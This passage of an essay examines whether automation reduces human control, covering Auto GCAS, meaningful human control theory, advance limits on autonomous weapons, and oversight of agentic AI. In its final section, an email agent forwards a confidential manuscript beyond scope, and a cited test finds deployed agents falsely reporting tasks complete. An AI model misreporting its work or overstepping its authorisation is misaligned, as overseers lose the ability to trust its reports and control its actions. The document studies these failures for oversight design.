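It also applies one level up, to a person supervising the motor. If the motor can go wrong in many ways and the person has only an off-switch, they can only leave it running or stop it. Those two responses are enough when stopping is acceptable for every fault, because many different faults then end in the same safe state and Ashby's assumption no longer holds. A lift can usually stop where it is, but an aircraft in flight can't.

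### The control paradox

People often introduce a technology to improve their control over a task and then fear that it will take control away from them. Di Nucci (2020) names this pattern in *The Control Paradox* and calls the fears understandable. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014) laid the philosophical groundwork in an earlier chapter, *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, where they argue that a lack of direct, conscious control is not in principle a reason to fear machines.

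Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio start with the human body. A beginner at tennis watches the racket. A good player's stroke has become automatic, so the player pays less attention to it and yet controls it better. They conclude that control is a capacity, distinct from the activity of controlling, and that a person can have either without the other. For example, a guard who watches the door of a bank all night while robbers tunnel in from below is engaged in controlling but does not have control.

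They then make the same point about the automatic lights in their office corridor. Nobody flips a switch any more, but the department's members have not lost control of the lights. They have outsourced the activity of controlling them, and may have gained control over their energy use, because the lights no longer depend on forgetful or lazy people. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio distinguish the stronger claim that outsourcing can increase control from the weaker claim that it need not reduce control. They think the weaker claim is enough to answer the sceptic, and it is very close to the first of the two claims at issue in this debate.

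Both claims hold only if people keep overall control of the system they delegate to. For the corridor lights, it is enough that a department meeting could reverse the decision, even if there is no off-switch on the wall. If university administrators imposed the lights and the department has no say, its members do not control them, however much they like them. The standard is higher for armed drones. A political leader who approved the drones but cannot shut them down may be responsible for what they do, but no longer controls them. Santoni de Sio later helped develop a different test, based on whether a machine's behaviour tracks human reasons.

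Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio accept that the criteria for control may vary with the context, but they don't say exactly why lights and drones need different standards. Time and harm seem to explain most of the difference. People have to be able to take back control at least as fast as the system can do damage. They can wait until the next meeting to fix a bad lighting system, but they have to stop a drone that has picked the wrong target before it attacks.

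They also say direct control is better when the routine guiding the delegated behaviour may conflict with the person's wider goals, or when an outsider might take over the behaviour and turn it against the person. Both situations are common with software, so the argument is less reassuring about real machines than it first seems.

The comparison with tennis also has a weakness. A player who stops watching the racket after years of practice shows skill, but a company that buys an automatic system may have no such skill. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio concede in a footnote that market pressure, rather than effectiveness, may lead people to delegate.

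An unused ability can also fade without anyone noticing. In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, a chapter introducing a handbook on Shneiderman's approach and its successors, Xu (2026) insists that people must keep leadership and ultimate authority as AI systems turn from tools into possible collaborators. But Xu also warns that autonomous AI can reduce situation awareness (a person's grasp of what is happening and what will happen next) and weaken manual skill, so a supervisor can keep the right to decide long after losing the ability to use it well.

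### The F-16 that pulls itself up

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) takes control of an aircraft from its pilot, so it is a hard test of the idea that delegation can increase control. Lockheed Martin developed it with NASA and the US Air Force Research Laboratory to stop pilots from flying undamaged fighters into the ground. Such crashes accounted for 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to Air Force statistics in Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS*.

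The system worked by the early 1990s, but the Air Force halted the programme. Shapiro describes how the programme was revived in *Point of Recovery*, an article for the Air Force's magazine. In 2003 Pete Mapes, a colonel and pilot physician, reviewed the case for the system and found that the earlier study had not related accidents to hours flown. After adding the hours, Mapes concluded that most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too late or were unable to react, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

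Auto GCAS predicts the jet's path and compares it with a digital map of the terrain. If a crash looks likely, it warns the pilot. If the pilot does nothing, the system rolls the wings level at the last instant and pulls up at 5g, or five times the force of gravity. Once the jet is on a safe path, the pilot has control again.

The designers of Auto GCAS ranked three requirements, from most to least important: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Fighter pilots fly low, attack targets on the ground and keep close formation, and a system that pulled up too early would get in their way. Auto GCAS waits until the last moment, which leaves an alert pilot almost as free as before. In tests that ended in 2010, it made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure.

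The override was harder to design. Pilots insisted on final authority over their aircraft, so an early test team let them override the system at any time. Mark Skoog, who worked on the tests, says in an account carried by NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, that even a slight push on the controls in the wrong direction could take the jet below its minimum safe height. In some recoveries, an override lasting 0.3 seconds made the jet lose hundreds of feet. The team therefore locked the pilot out of roll and yaw (tilting the jet and swinging its nose sideways) during the recovery. The pilot could still pull up harder, and could always turn the system off with a paddle switch at the base of the control stick.

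Lockheed Martin lists a pilot override for the system in service too. According to Space Daily, that system locks the pilot's controls during the recovery and returns full control once the jet has cleared the terrain.

One of the pilots it saved was a student who blacked out in a turn of more than 8g. As Shapiro tells it, the jet fell from over three miles up to under 4,400 feet in seconds, while the instructor radioed the student to recover. The student was less than four seconds from impact when the jet rolled upright and climbed. According to Lockheed Martin, the student woke during the recovery and pulled harder. The Air Force Safety Center told Popular Science about two other pilots who lost consciousness over Nevada and also woke during the pull-up and helped.

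Auto GCAS has saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to the latest count, which the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli branch gave in December 2026 when announcing that Israel's F-16s would get the system (NEWSru.co.il, *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей*, 2026). The count may be several years out of date, because Lockheed Martin's own page has the same totals and still describes F-16 installations due in 2020 as a future plan. EurAsian Times' *F-22 'Disaster Averted'* reports that the system has also saved three F-22s. The US Navy is about to install it on its Super Hornets and Growlers, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS*.

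A count of rescues has the same gap Mapes found in the earlier study. It has no denominator and leaves out any crashes the system failed to prevent. The individual rescues are still persuasive, because it is fairly clear what would have happened to an unconscious pilot in a diving jet.

These unconscious pilots are the most dramatic cases, but a disoriented pilot is better evidence that control can rise with autonomy. The unconscious pilots had no control left to lose, and the software might be better described as protecting them. One of the three F-22 pilots became disoriented over Alaska in 2020. A disoriented pilot can be awake, with a hand on the stick, and steering towards the ground without knowing it. Like the bad tennis player, they are controlling without control. A machine that overrides their hands for a few seconds gives them what they want, which is to avoid hitting the ground.

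Auto GCAS therefore seems to pass the test for a sound counterexample to the rule that more autonomy means less control. The machine now performs the recovery from a dive, which it used to leave to the pilot. Over a whole flight, the same pilot has more power than before over whether the jet hits the ground, but gives up some control over roll and yaw during the recovery. The override tests show that this was a real trade-off, because full authority over the stick would have left pilots with less power to stay alive.

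Pilots' attitudes to Auto GCAS moved in the opposite direction from the one Di Nucci's paradox describes. They resisted the system before they had it, and Skoog told AOPA, an American pilots' association, that opinion reversed completely within weeks of its arrival. That may be because pilots could easily see the rescues and the system rarely interfered. MCAS, on an airliner, also took control of pitch, but the manual did not mention it, so pilots could not form an opinion of it before the first crash.

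### Control over different things

The main objection to Shneiderman's square is that when it rates a system high on both automation and human control, the two ratings refer to different variables. In a lift, the passenger chooses the floor and the machine controls the motor. On this view, the trade-off still holds for each variable taken alone, because the person does not make the decisions that the machine makes. The lift looks like an exception only because the square measures automation by the motor and human control by the choice of floor.

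Shneiderman's own examples give this objection some support. He places anti-lock brakes, which rapidly release and reapply to keep the wheels from locking, in the quadrant with low human control, beside pacemakers and airbags. Later he lists them among the examples that combine high human control with high automation. Both placements are reasonable, because the driver cannot control the individual brake pulses but can better keep the car's grip on the road. "High human control" therefore has no definite meaning until someone specifies which variable is being controlled, and the diagram does not specify one.

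The objection weakens the claim itself less, because in some cases the variable stays the same. One of Shneiderman's simpler examples is a thermostat. Someone who tends a stove to keep a room at 20 degrees often misses that temperature. A thermostat turns the heating on and off automatically, which is more autonomy, and keeps the room closer to 20 degrees. The person and the variable, room temperature, are the same in both cases. The resident chooses the temperature and the thermostat maintains it, so both control it, at different levels. Auto GCAS works similarly, with the standing goal of staying clear of the ground.

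The usual reply about the lift is that people want control over the goal, not the motor. Chin and colleagues build this into their definition of control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them. They add that losing control at a lower, less crucial level need not mean losing it at a higher one. Conn (2017), in *When Should Machines Make Decisions?*, gives the example that most people let Google Maps choose the route but may not want the car to choose the destination.

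This reply works for lifts, because a passenger cares about almost nothing except reaching the right floor. It fails when the means matter too. A driver's stated goal is the destination, but the driver may also care about avoiding tolls or an ex-partner's house. The more freedom a machine has to choose its means, the more of these unstated wishes it can violate while still reaching the goal. In 2003 the Patriot units in Iraq largely achieved their goal of stopping ballistic missiles, but they also shot down two friendly jets. A commander who controlled only the goal would have had no say over whether the units fired on those jets.

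The view also fails when a person values doing the activity and not just its result. A self-playing piano gives its owner complete control over which tune it plays, but a pianist wants to play the music themselves.

Whether human control rises with autonomy also depends on whose goal is considered. When automatic lifts replaced attendants, the attendants' control over the lift fell to zero while the passengers' control rose. Something similar could happen with cars. Shneiderman hopes that by 2040 self-driving cars will combine high automation with high human control, and suggests that regional centres, rather like air traffic control, could supervise thousands of cars. The centres' staff would hold much of that control, so the people in the cars might have less than they do now, even if the total had gone up. Chin and colleagues point out that one group can be in control of a situation in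 which another has lost control.

Finally, a person's control over the goal can depend on the lower-level control they gave up. Shneiderman lists two unsolved difficulties of this kind: people lose skills that they may need when automation fails, and they find it hard to stay vigilant when they have little to do. Neither affects the result while the machine works, but when it fails, the person may be able to reach the goal only by hand. The crew in the first 737 MAX crash wanted to keep flying throughout, but to do so they had to override software that nobody had told them about.

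## Control as responsiveness to human reasons

A machine can reach a person's goal by means the person would have refused, as the Patriot units did in Iraq. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, propose a test that covers means as well as goals. They say a machine is under meaningful human control only if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and at least one person understands both the machine and their own responsibility for what it does. Neither condition specifies how much a person must do while the machine runs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven therefore hold that people can and should combine high autonomy with human control.

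When they wrote, campaigners, scholars and several governments had endorsed "meaningful human control" over weapons, but nobody had given lawmakers or engineers a detailed theory of it.

### Guidance control

The account borrows from the debate on free will. Compatibilists think that people can be responsible for their actions even if earlier causes, such as genes and upbringing, fully explain them. In 1998 John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, two philosophers in this tradition, argued that responsibility requires "guidance control", which has two parts:

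- The process that leads to the action must be moderately responsive to reasons. Given a strong reason to act differently, it would recognise that reason and act on it in a broad enough range of circumstances.
- The process must be the person's own. The person must have taken responsibility for it, which includes seeing that their choices affect the world and that others may praise or blame them for the effects.

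Someone with a severe fear of open spaces may see a stranger in trouble on the street and know that they ought to help, but be unable to leave the house. Their decision process detects the reason to help but doesn't lead them to act on it. A brainwashed person, by contrast, may respond very well to reasons, but the reasons are somebody else's. A person who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has no influence over how it lands, but is still responsible for the result because they chose the method knowingly.

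Fischer and Ravizza look at how the actual process would have worked if the reasons had been different. They don't require that the person could have brought about a different situation. This makes the theory easier to apply to machines, because people can study how a machine would behave in other circumstances even if nobody can intervene once it is running.

Fischer and Ravizza mainly had in mind processes inside one person's head. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend the idea by treating a machine as part of the process through which people act. They draw on the philosophical view that the mind can extend beyond the brain. The process can then include several people, the rules they follow, and the sensors and software they use.

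### Tracking and tracing

The reason-responsive part of guidance control becomes the *tracking* condition, which requires that the machine's behaviour would change if the relevant human reasons or facts were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven take the term from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. In an example they use, a tennis fan leaves the room during a Wimbledon final, comes back to see Federer win, and switches off the television. Unknown to the fan, rain had stopped play and the BBC was showing the previous year's final. Federer then wins the real match too. The fan's belief is true and well supported but isn't knowledge, because the fan would have believed the same thing if Federer had lost the real match.

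For a military system that reports whether children are near a target, tracking the facts means that two statements are true:

1. If there were no children, the system would not report any.
2. If there were children, the system would report them.

A good record is not enough to establish that a system responds to the relevant human reasons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs and seemed to do it perfectly. Most of the wolf pictures had snow in the background, and the software was relying on the snow, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

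The machine must also track reasons. If the commander no longer has a good reason to attack, the attack should not go ahead. Tracking doesn't have to be perfect, but people must set a reasonable threshold for each purpose. Whether a machine tracks something can depend on who is using it. A fuel gauge that always reads 10% too high tracks the fuel level for a crew who know about the error, but not for a new crew who don't.

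The ownership part of guidance control becomes the *tracing* condition. Moral philosophers already use this idea for drunk drivers, who may be unable to control a car when they crash but are responsible because they chose to drink before driving. For machines, the outcome must trace back to at least one person involved in the design or use who can understand both what the machine can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for the outcome.

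Tracing requires the same person to understand the system and accept moral responsibility for its effects. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but assume that its moral consequences are the commanders' business, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Tracing fails in this case even though everyone means well.

These conditions explain why having a person in the loop can add little human control. Suppose a person must press a firing button whenever a light comes on, and both tanks and buses set it off. The person may care about sparing buses, but they see only the light, so they press the button either way. Tracking fails because their reason cannot affect the result. If they also don't know what sets off the light, or think the decision is the machine's, they do not satisfy tracing. A designer might satisfy it instead,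 but the person at the button would still contribute only the physical act of pressing it.

The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were not in a much better position. They had every reason to spare a British jet, but they had to decide whether to fire without knowing, as others did, that the software made such mistakes.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven think that existing robotic weapons would fail the test if they started attacks without supervision in a changing environment such as a battlefield. They leave open whether future weapons could pass. They do not require someone to approve each attack, since people can exercise control from a distance in space and time.

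### Braking now and getting home safely

A person usually has several reasons for one action. A driver may steer right to leave the motorway, get home, go to bed early and do well at work the next day. *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness* (Mecacci and Santoni de Sio, 2019) arranges such reasons on a scale. Proximal reasons, such as the intention to brake now, are simple and close to the action. Distal reasons, such as the plan to get home safely, are more general and influence action through proximal ones. Traffic laws and social norms are further along the scale and involve lawmakers and the public as well as the driver.

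Whether a reason is proximal depends only on its position relative to other reasons on the scale. A person on Earth who steers a Mars rover away from a crater therefore has a proximal reason, even though the rover responds about 14 minutes later.

They apply the scale to cars that either a person or a machine can drive, starting with a fatal crash in 2016. A Tesla Model S was in "autopilot" mode, which required the driver to stay alert and ready to take over. Its sensors failed to recognise a lorry crossing the road, and the driver, who had ignored several warnings to take the wheel, did not brake. The company argued in its defence that the driver had not monitored the car properly.

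The car would have stopped if the driver had braked in time, so it responded to the driver's proximal reasons, and a test of those reasons alone would have found nothing wrong. But the driver also wanted to arrive alive, and the car failed to respond to this distal reason. It did not detect the lorry or recognize that the driver was unlikely to step in, so it never slowed down and pulled over. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio call this a control gap, because the driver had stopped pursuing the goal by hand and the machine had not reliably taken over. They conclude that more automation could have given the driver more control, provided that it responded to the right reasons.

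They then suggest two rules that a car could follow:

1. Respond to a proximal reason if, and only if, it does not conflict with a more distal one.
2. Of the reasons that pass this test, respond to the most proximal.

In their first fictional example, Lucy dislikes autopilots and drives herself home in thick fog. Her car lets her steer until it swerves around a wreck she hasn't seen. Like Auto GCAS, it briefly overrides her steering to give her what she wants. John comes along the same road on autopilot. He knows he ought to help the victims but doesn't feel like it, so he grabs the wheel and accelerates. The car disconnects the wheel and pedals, pulls over and tells him to put on his safety vest and help. Here a legal duty to rescue overrides both John's plan and his proximal reasons.

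Mecacci and Santoni de Sio do not recommend John's car, and say other rules could give drivers more freedom. But the car's rules have a problem even without the law. Someone who sets off for work, feels ill and turns the car round has a proximal reason that conflicts with a distal one, so under these rules the car should keep driving to work. A defender could reply that the driver now has a new distal plan, but the car would have to infer that from the same turn of the wheel, which might equally be a mistake.

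### One car at two levels of autonomy

We can use the tracking and tracing conditions to compare a car's manual and automatic modes, as long as we consider the same person and the same variable in both. Here, the person is the driver and the variable is whether the journey ends without a collision. In manual mode, where the driver steers and brakes, tracking is good while the driver is alert but poor when the driver is drowsy. Tracing usually holds, because a licensed driver knows roughly what the car can do and who will be to blame for a crash.

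In automatic mode, the car steers and brakes by itself on motorways, so it has more autonomy. How the driver's control changes depends on how well the mode works and what the driver knows about it. The three versions below are imaginary.

| Automatic mode | Tracking | Tracing by the driver | Driver's control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detects lorries as well as an alert driver does, and stops safely if the driver doesn't respond. The driver knows its limits. | Better, because it also works when the driver is drowsy | Holds | Rises |
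| Prevents some crashes caused by drowsiness, but causes about as many by missing lorries. The driver knows its limits. | About the same overall | Holds | Stays about the same |
| Often misses lorries and keeps going if the driver doesn't respond. The driver overestimates it. | Worse | Fails | Falls |

Mixed cases are harder, such as a car that becomes much better at avoiding collisions but that nobody understands well any more. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat tracking and tracing as necessary conditions, so this car would be outside meaningful human control however safely it drove. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio prefer to treat them as criteria that a system can meet to different degrees. That is more useful for comparing two cars, but they do not say how much extra tracking would make up for a loss of tracing.

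To some extent, this approach settles the first of the two claims by definition. Hepworth and colleagues defined control as direct intervention, so autonomy had to reduce it, whereas a definition based on responsiveness lets control survive without any intervention. But this definition only allows control and autonomy to rise together and does not guarantee that they will, as the third car shows. Road tests and studies of drivers would have to establish which row a real car belongs in.

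### Whose reasons, and whether following them is control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons be human ones. They say that people must work out case by case whose reasons are relevant. In their view, a machine that doesn't always follow its operator may still be under meaningful human control if it follows designers or lawmakers instead. An automated car, for example, should follow traffic law and some unwritten conventions of the road, but perhaps not one driver's peculiar interpretation of them.

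When John's car forces him to stop at an accident, lawmakers control whether it stops, not John. The account can describe this conflict but does not settle who should win. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio accept that reasonable people may disagree about this.

Even one person's reasons may not settle what to do. In *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, Kozlovski (2025) argues that such cases challenge both tracking and tracing. A patient may have good reasons for a treatment that prolongs life and equally serious reasons for one that causes less pain. If these reasons favour neither treatment overall, a machine that recommends one is not choosing it in response to the patient's reasons, but it isn't going against them either.

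It is also unclear whether tracking measures control or just good behaviour, since the relevant reasons are supposed to be moral. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that a machine can be under meaningful human control and still do wrong. They give the example of a commander who uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war. The weapon responds to the commander's bad reasons, so both conditions for control hold and the commander is to blame. Yet they also say that autonomous weapons fail the tracking condition, partly because the weapons cannot follow the reasoning that international law requires. These two judgements are consistent only if the relevant reasons are the commander's in the first case and the law's in the second.

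Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, argues that a system must track normative reasons, the reasons that really count for or against an action, whatever a person's motives. That would make it harder to call a wicked use of a machine "meaningful" control, but it would also seem to imply that the commander's weapon is out of control while it does exactly what the commander wants.

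People's actual reasons are the better choice for judging whether autonomy reduces control, because they make control simple to test. We can change what a person wants and see whether the machine's behaviour changes too. If a car drives safely whatever its passengers want, its safe driving is no evidence that they control it.

### The thermostat

Wood (2026), in *Autonomous and AI-enabled systems*, objects that people have meaningful control over many things that track no moral reasons. In Wood's example, the owner of an office thermostat sets it to 72°F (about 22°C). A colleague with a medical condition is coming to a meeting and may fall ill if the room is too cold. This is a moral reason to turn up the heat, but the thermostat cannot respond to it.

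To meet the possible objection that a thermostat is merely automatic, Wood adds sensors and machine learning, so that the device estimates how warm the room feels to its owner and adjusts the heating. Wood also supposes that the owner can change the settings only early in the morning. On the day of the meeting, the owner wears a thick sweater, and the device lowers the temperature. The colleague may suffer, but in Wood's view the thermostat is still very much under the control of its owner, who has failed to think about the colleague. Control can be negligent, as when someone fires a gun blindly into the air. That person controls the gun, though Wood grants that they do not control exactly where the bullets land.

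Mecacci and Santoni de Sio have a partial answer, because they apply tracking to the whole system, including its people. With an ordinary thermostat, an owner who remembered the colleague would turn the dial, so the room's temperature responds to the owner's reasons. This answer does not cover the thermostat whose settings lock in the morning. An owner who remembers at noon cannot change the afternoon's temperature, because their control over it ended when the settings locked.

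Part of the disagreement is therefore about which variable is controlled, and when. The owner controls the setting in the morning but not the colleague's health in the afternoon, just as the careless shooter controls the gun but not the point of impact. The objection still has some force, because the owner seems clearly responsible for the colleague's illness even though the device did not track the reason that mattered. Tracking therefore looks too strict as a condition for every controlled machine. It works better as a measure of how closely a machine's behaviour follows a person's reasons. In Wood's own theory, control lies in the limits that people set before use.

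### Can machines meet the conditions?

Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, argues that only persons can satisfy Fischer and Ravizza's two conditions. On this reading, owning a decision process involves belonging to a community whose members can demand reasons from one another and respond to blame with a justification or remorse. Battaglia draws on the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that making a claim means taking on a commitment that others may challenge. Software produces outputs without taking on commitments or recognising anyone's right to an explanation. Battaglia thinks this supports, at least in principle, the view that it is wrong to give machines authority over life and death, however advanced they become.

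Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can accept most of this. They do not require a machine to have a general capacity for moral understanding, and their tracing condition assigns the role of ownership to a person. Battaglia's argument is a good reason not to let software fill that role, but it does not show that people lose control when they act through software.

Ownership is even harder to transfer to machines than responsiveness. People live with their own habits for years, whereas a carmaker can change a car's software overnight. If the car then behaves differently and the driver does not know why, it is hard to call the process the driver's own. An engineer at the company may understand the change and accept responsibility for it, which would satisfy tracing. But the outcome would then trace back to the engineer, and the driver would have lost some control.

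### Design principles and measurement

Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, tries to make the account usable by designers. Calvert reviewed work on defence, automated driving and healthcare, along with related ideas such as certification, and derived nine principles:

1. Distinguish the people close to a machine's operation from those who influence it at a distance.
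2. Meet the tracing condition.
3. Meet the tracking condition.
4. Look at the whole system, including the institutions around the machine.
5. Use the account to evaluate machines as well as to design them.
6. Keep improving the machine and its users, through deliberate changes from outside and through experience.
7. Involve a broad range of stakeholders in design and evaluation.
8. Make clear how the person and the machine share control.
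9. Build in redundancy, so that one failure does not lead to disaster.

Redundancy was added to the original theory, and it would have helped in the 2016 crash. A car that stopped itself when the driver failed to respond would not have depended on either the driver or the lorry detector working perfectly. The principle of continual improvement may strengthen tracking but weaken tracing. Calvert expects a machine that learns in use to get better at following human reasons, but what its users have learned about it may become outdated as it changes.

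Tracing is the easier condition to measure. An investigator can list the people involved, test what each knows about the machine's limits, and find out whether they think they are responsible for it. Calvert describes an earlier model for automated cars that scores how much meaningful control each person involved can exert.

Tracking is less developed, and Calvert leaves its technical details outside the framework, but Nozick's two statements suggest a way to measure how well a machine tracks facts. Testers could run a car through 200 simulated drives, identical except that a lorry crosses the road in half of them. The car's miss rate is the share of lorries it fails to brake for, and its false-alarm rate is the share of empty roads on which it brakes. Testers could measure how well the car tracks reasons by keeping the road the same and changing the driver's instructions.

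These tests would produce several numbers, and the theory gives no way to combine them into one score for control. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, describe meaningful human control as more a philosophy of control than a specific theory that people can act on. That still seems fair where people's reasons are unstated. A tester can check whether a car avoids toll roads when asked, but it is much harder to test for a wish that the driver discovers only when the car turns down the wrong street.

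## Control through limits set before the machine acts

A driver who realizes halfway through a journey that they want to go somewhere else can still give the car a new destination. Some machines accept no new instructions once they are running, which leaves people off the loop. Wood argues that people can still have meaningful control over these machines, because they decide beforehand which machine to use, where, for how long and against what.

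Wood adopts Sean Welsh's distinction between a weapon's "policy loop", in which people write its rules, and its "firing loop", in which the weapon carries them out. Wood argues that meaningful control requires a person only in the policy loop. Wood assumes that the people who deploy the weapon are trying in good faith to obey the law, and that the weapon does not keep learning in the field, since it could then depart from the rules they gave it.

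### Limits on place, time and target

Some limits are physical. A weapon that carries a single grenade can't bring down a multi-storey building, and a weapon with a range of five miles can't attack a city fifty miles away. These limits hold even if the software misclassifies what it detects. A timer that switches the weapon off an hour after launch is nearly as dependable, barring a malfunction.

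Other limits make up for a known weakness. Wood imagines an anti-tank weapon that uses radar, engine noise and ground vibration to find its targets. It can tell tanks from cars but not from bulldozers or heavy farm machinery. Deployers who know this can keep it away from farmland and building sites, or launch it at night, when enemy tanks may be moving but farm machinery probably isn't. They can also require all the sensors to agree before it fires. On soft ground, where tanks cause little vibration, that rule might stop the weapon from firing at all, so they may switch off the vibration sensor. Where tanks and bulldozers mix, they can add a camera and load a list of markings that identify vehicles the weapon must never attack.

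Some invented numbers show how much such limits can do. The average number of bulldozers attacked by mistake is:

bulldozers in range per hour × hours of operation × share mistaken for tanks

If two bulldozers an hour come within range by day, and the weapon mistakes half of them for tanks, a one-hour mission destroys one bulldozer on average (2 × 1 × 0.5). If only one bulldozer comes within range every 50 hours at night, the average falls to 0.01 (0.02 × 1 × 0.5), or one bulldozer in a hundred missions. Deploying the weapon at night therefore cuts the mistakes a hundredfold without improving its sensors or reducing its autonomy. But the figure of 0.02 relies on a forecast that few farmers will be working at night. If the harvest has started and they are working through the night, the forecast is wrong, and nobody can call the weapon back.

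Devitt (2023), in another work titled *Meaningful Human Command*, compares limits of this kind to an advance care directive, in which a patient sets out the treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. An "advance control directive" would set limits in advance for machines that act too fast for people to follow, or so slowly that nobody could keep paying attention. Commanders would first study the machine in simulation, slowing down a cyber defence system until they could work through each of its decisions, or speeding up a long undersea patrol. Devitt proposes the method but does not specify which limits a directive should contain.

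This idea is appealing because people can do the careful thinking when they have time for it. That avoids some of the limits of human attention and speed in the second claim. It helps less with the limits of human understanding, because people still have to imagine the situations the machine will meet.

### Extending a will or offloading it

Wood calls a machine "will-extending" if its users know it well enough to foresee roughly what it will do and to narrow the range of possible results. A combatant who wants to destroy every armoured vehicle in one square of the map, and launches a weapon that can do so, has extended their will to each one the weapon hits. If the weapon hits a bulldozer instead, and the combatant knew of that risk and took precautions, Wood still considers it under meaningful control. Wood compares the combatant to a soldier who throws a grenade into a building from which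 enemies are firing, knowing that civilians might be inside.

A "will-offloading" machine leads people to hand over their judgement. Wood's main example is AI decision support, which recommends targets for people to approve or reject. A person makes every final choice, but only after seeing the machine's recommendation, which influences their thinking. Someone who trusts the machine more than themselves may simply agree with it. Wood thinks this can do as much harm as autonomous weapons, or more, although good design and training can prevent it.

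This reverses the usual ranking, in which a person in the loop has more control than a person off it. The Tornado shooting supports Wood, since the Patriot crew made the final decision with little information besides the software's classification. But the two kinds of system are harder to separate than Wood suggests. An officer planning a launch may take the map square, the hour and the target profile from a decision-support system. The weapon, which supposedly extends the officer's will, then carries out a judgement that the officer has already offloaded.

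Wood's argument also shows less about the first claim than it may seem to. Wood says people control the processes they set in motion but never fully control outcomes. The deployers of the anti-tank weapon, like the crew of a naval gun, choose the class of target but not the particular vehicle. Unlike that crew, they can't shut the weapon down. So people keep some control under full autonomy, but it may well be less than if an officer approved each shot. It stays about the same only where live approval would have added little, for example because the officer would have seen only the weapon's own sensor readings.

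### Bans in disguise

Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control" when calling on the British government to regulate autonomous weapons. He wanted control over "individual attacks", and Human Rights Watch has asked for the same. Wood objects that no off-the-loop weapon could meet this standard, so it amounts to a ban presented as a condition of use.

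Wood also thinks the standard rules out too much. Many anti-missile systems and the active protection systems that defend vehicles often work with nobody in or on the loop. Defensive cyber tools may also have to act without people. Even an ordinary shell that scatters smaller warheads over an area might count as making many individual attacks, none of which the gunner can foresee exactly.

The charge that this standard is a disguised ban is a little unfair to Human Rights Watch, which openly argues that only a ban can guarantee this kind of control. And a standard isn't wrong just because some weapons can never meet it. Wood's stronger point is that few people want to ban missile defences. Critics can answer by proposing different rules for different targets. The ICRC, for instance, wants to prohibit autonomous weapons that target people, a rule that would still allow a ship's gun that shoots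 down missiles.

### The secretary agent

An AI agent that works every day gives its deployers many chances to learn from it, unlike a weapon that flies once. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (Baum, Kiener and colleagues, 2026) bases its account of advance control on this repetition. A person, called the principal, sets the conditions under which an agent acts, inspects what it did, and revises the conditions. The principal does more of the planning, teaching and learning on Sheridan's list of tasks, and less of the monitoring.

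Their example is the leader of a research group whose agent handles professional correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts routine replies, schedules meetings and declines low-priority requests, at a rate of dozens of items an hour. If the leader approved every item, there would be little point in having the agent. The leader therefore starts by writing what Baum and colleagues call a normative agenda, which has four kinds of content:

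- **Purposes:** what the agent should pursue, and which purpose comes first when two conflict.
- **Authorisation boundaries:** the actions, tools, data and people that are in or out of scope.
- **Considerations:** values and commitments for the agent to weigh where the rules run out, such as the leader's duty to supervise students and to keep unpublished work confidential.
- **Escalation triggers:** conditions in which the agent must stop and ask, such as high uncertainty, high stakes or an unfamiliar kind of request.

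Much of this comes from the leader's existing roles. A supervisor owes students time, and a university may have its own rules on confidentiality. But the rules have exceptions. For example, the agent may normally turn down unsolicited media requests, but not if the journalist is a long-standing collaborator. Baum and colleagues doubt that anyone could write down every exception in advance, so they want the agenda to give the agent reasons as well as rules.

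Once the agent starts work, three kinds of mechanism keep it to the agenda: training that makes it responsive to the reasons given, features of its own software that block certain actions, and outside barriers such as network restrictions and alarms that call in a person.

At the end of the week, the leader inspects the record. The agent had a sensible reason for declining each meeting, such as a slot that was already taken, but it mostly turned away students, who tend to ask at short notice and so lose out to earlier commitments. It also forwarded a confidential, unpublished manuscript half a dozen times, each time to someone with a plausible reason to see it, and the manuscript is now circulating widely. The leader then revises the agenda, perhaps by reserving time for students and tightening the rule on manuscripts, and the agent works under the new version. Baum and colleagues call this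 repeated process a spiral, because each round should leave the agenda better than the last.

The declined meetings are a good argument for their view, because no single refusal was clearly wrong and a leader who approved them one by one might have missed the pattern too. The manuscript is weaker support, because the revision prevents only the next leak. The spiral suits work in which early mistakes are small and reversible. In other work, the agenda has to be nearly right the first time. Baum and colleagues suggest testing draft agendas on simulated runs, which would catch only the problems that the simulation reproduces.

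### Four kinds of failure, and the illusion of control

Baum and colleagues identify four ways this arrangement can fail and say who should be held responsible for each. The examples here apply their categories to the declined meetings.

| Failure | Example | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | The leader never mentions students in the agenda | The leader |
| Translation | The leader mentions them, but the system can't put the instruction into a form the agent can use | The provider |
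| Compliance | The agent has the instruction and still turns students away | The provider |
| Inspection | The leader doesn't read the record, or the record is unreadable | The leader if careless, the provider if the record is unreadable |

Compliance failures have already occurred in practice. Baum and colleagues cite a live test of deployed agents that found 11 types of failure, including agents that reported a task as complete when it wasn't. An inspector who relied on those agents' reports would not have known the task was unfinished.

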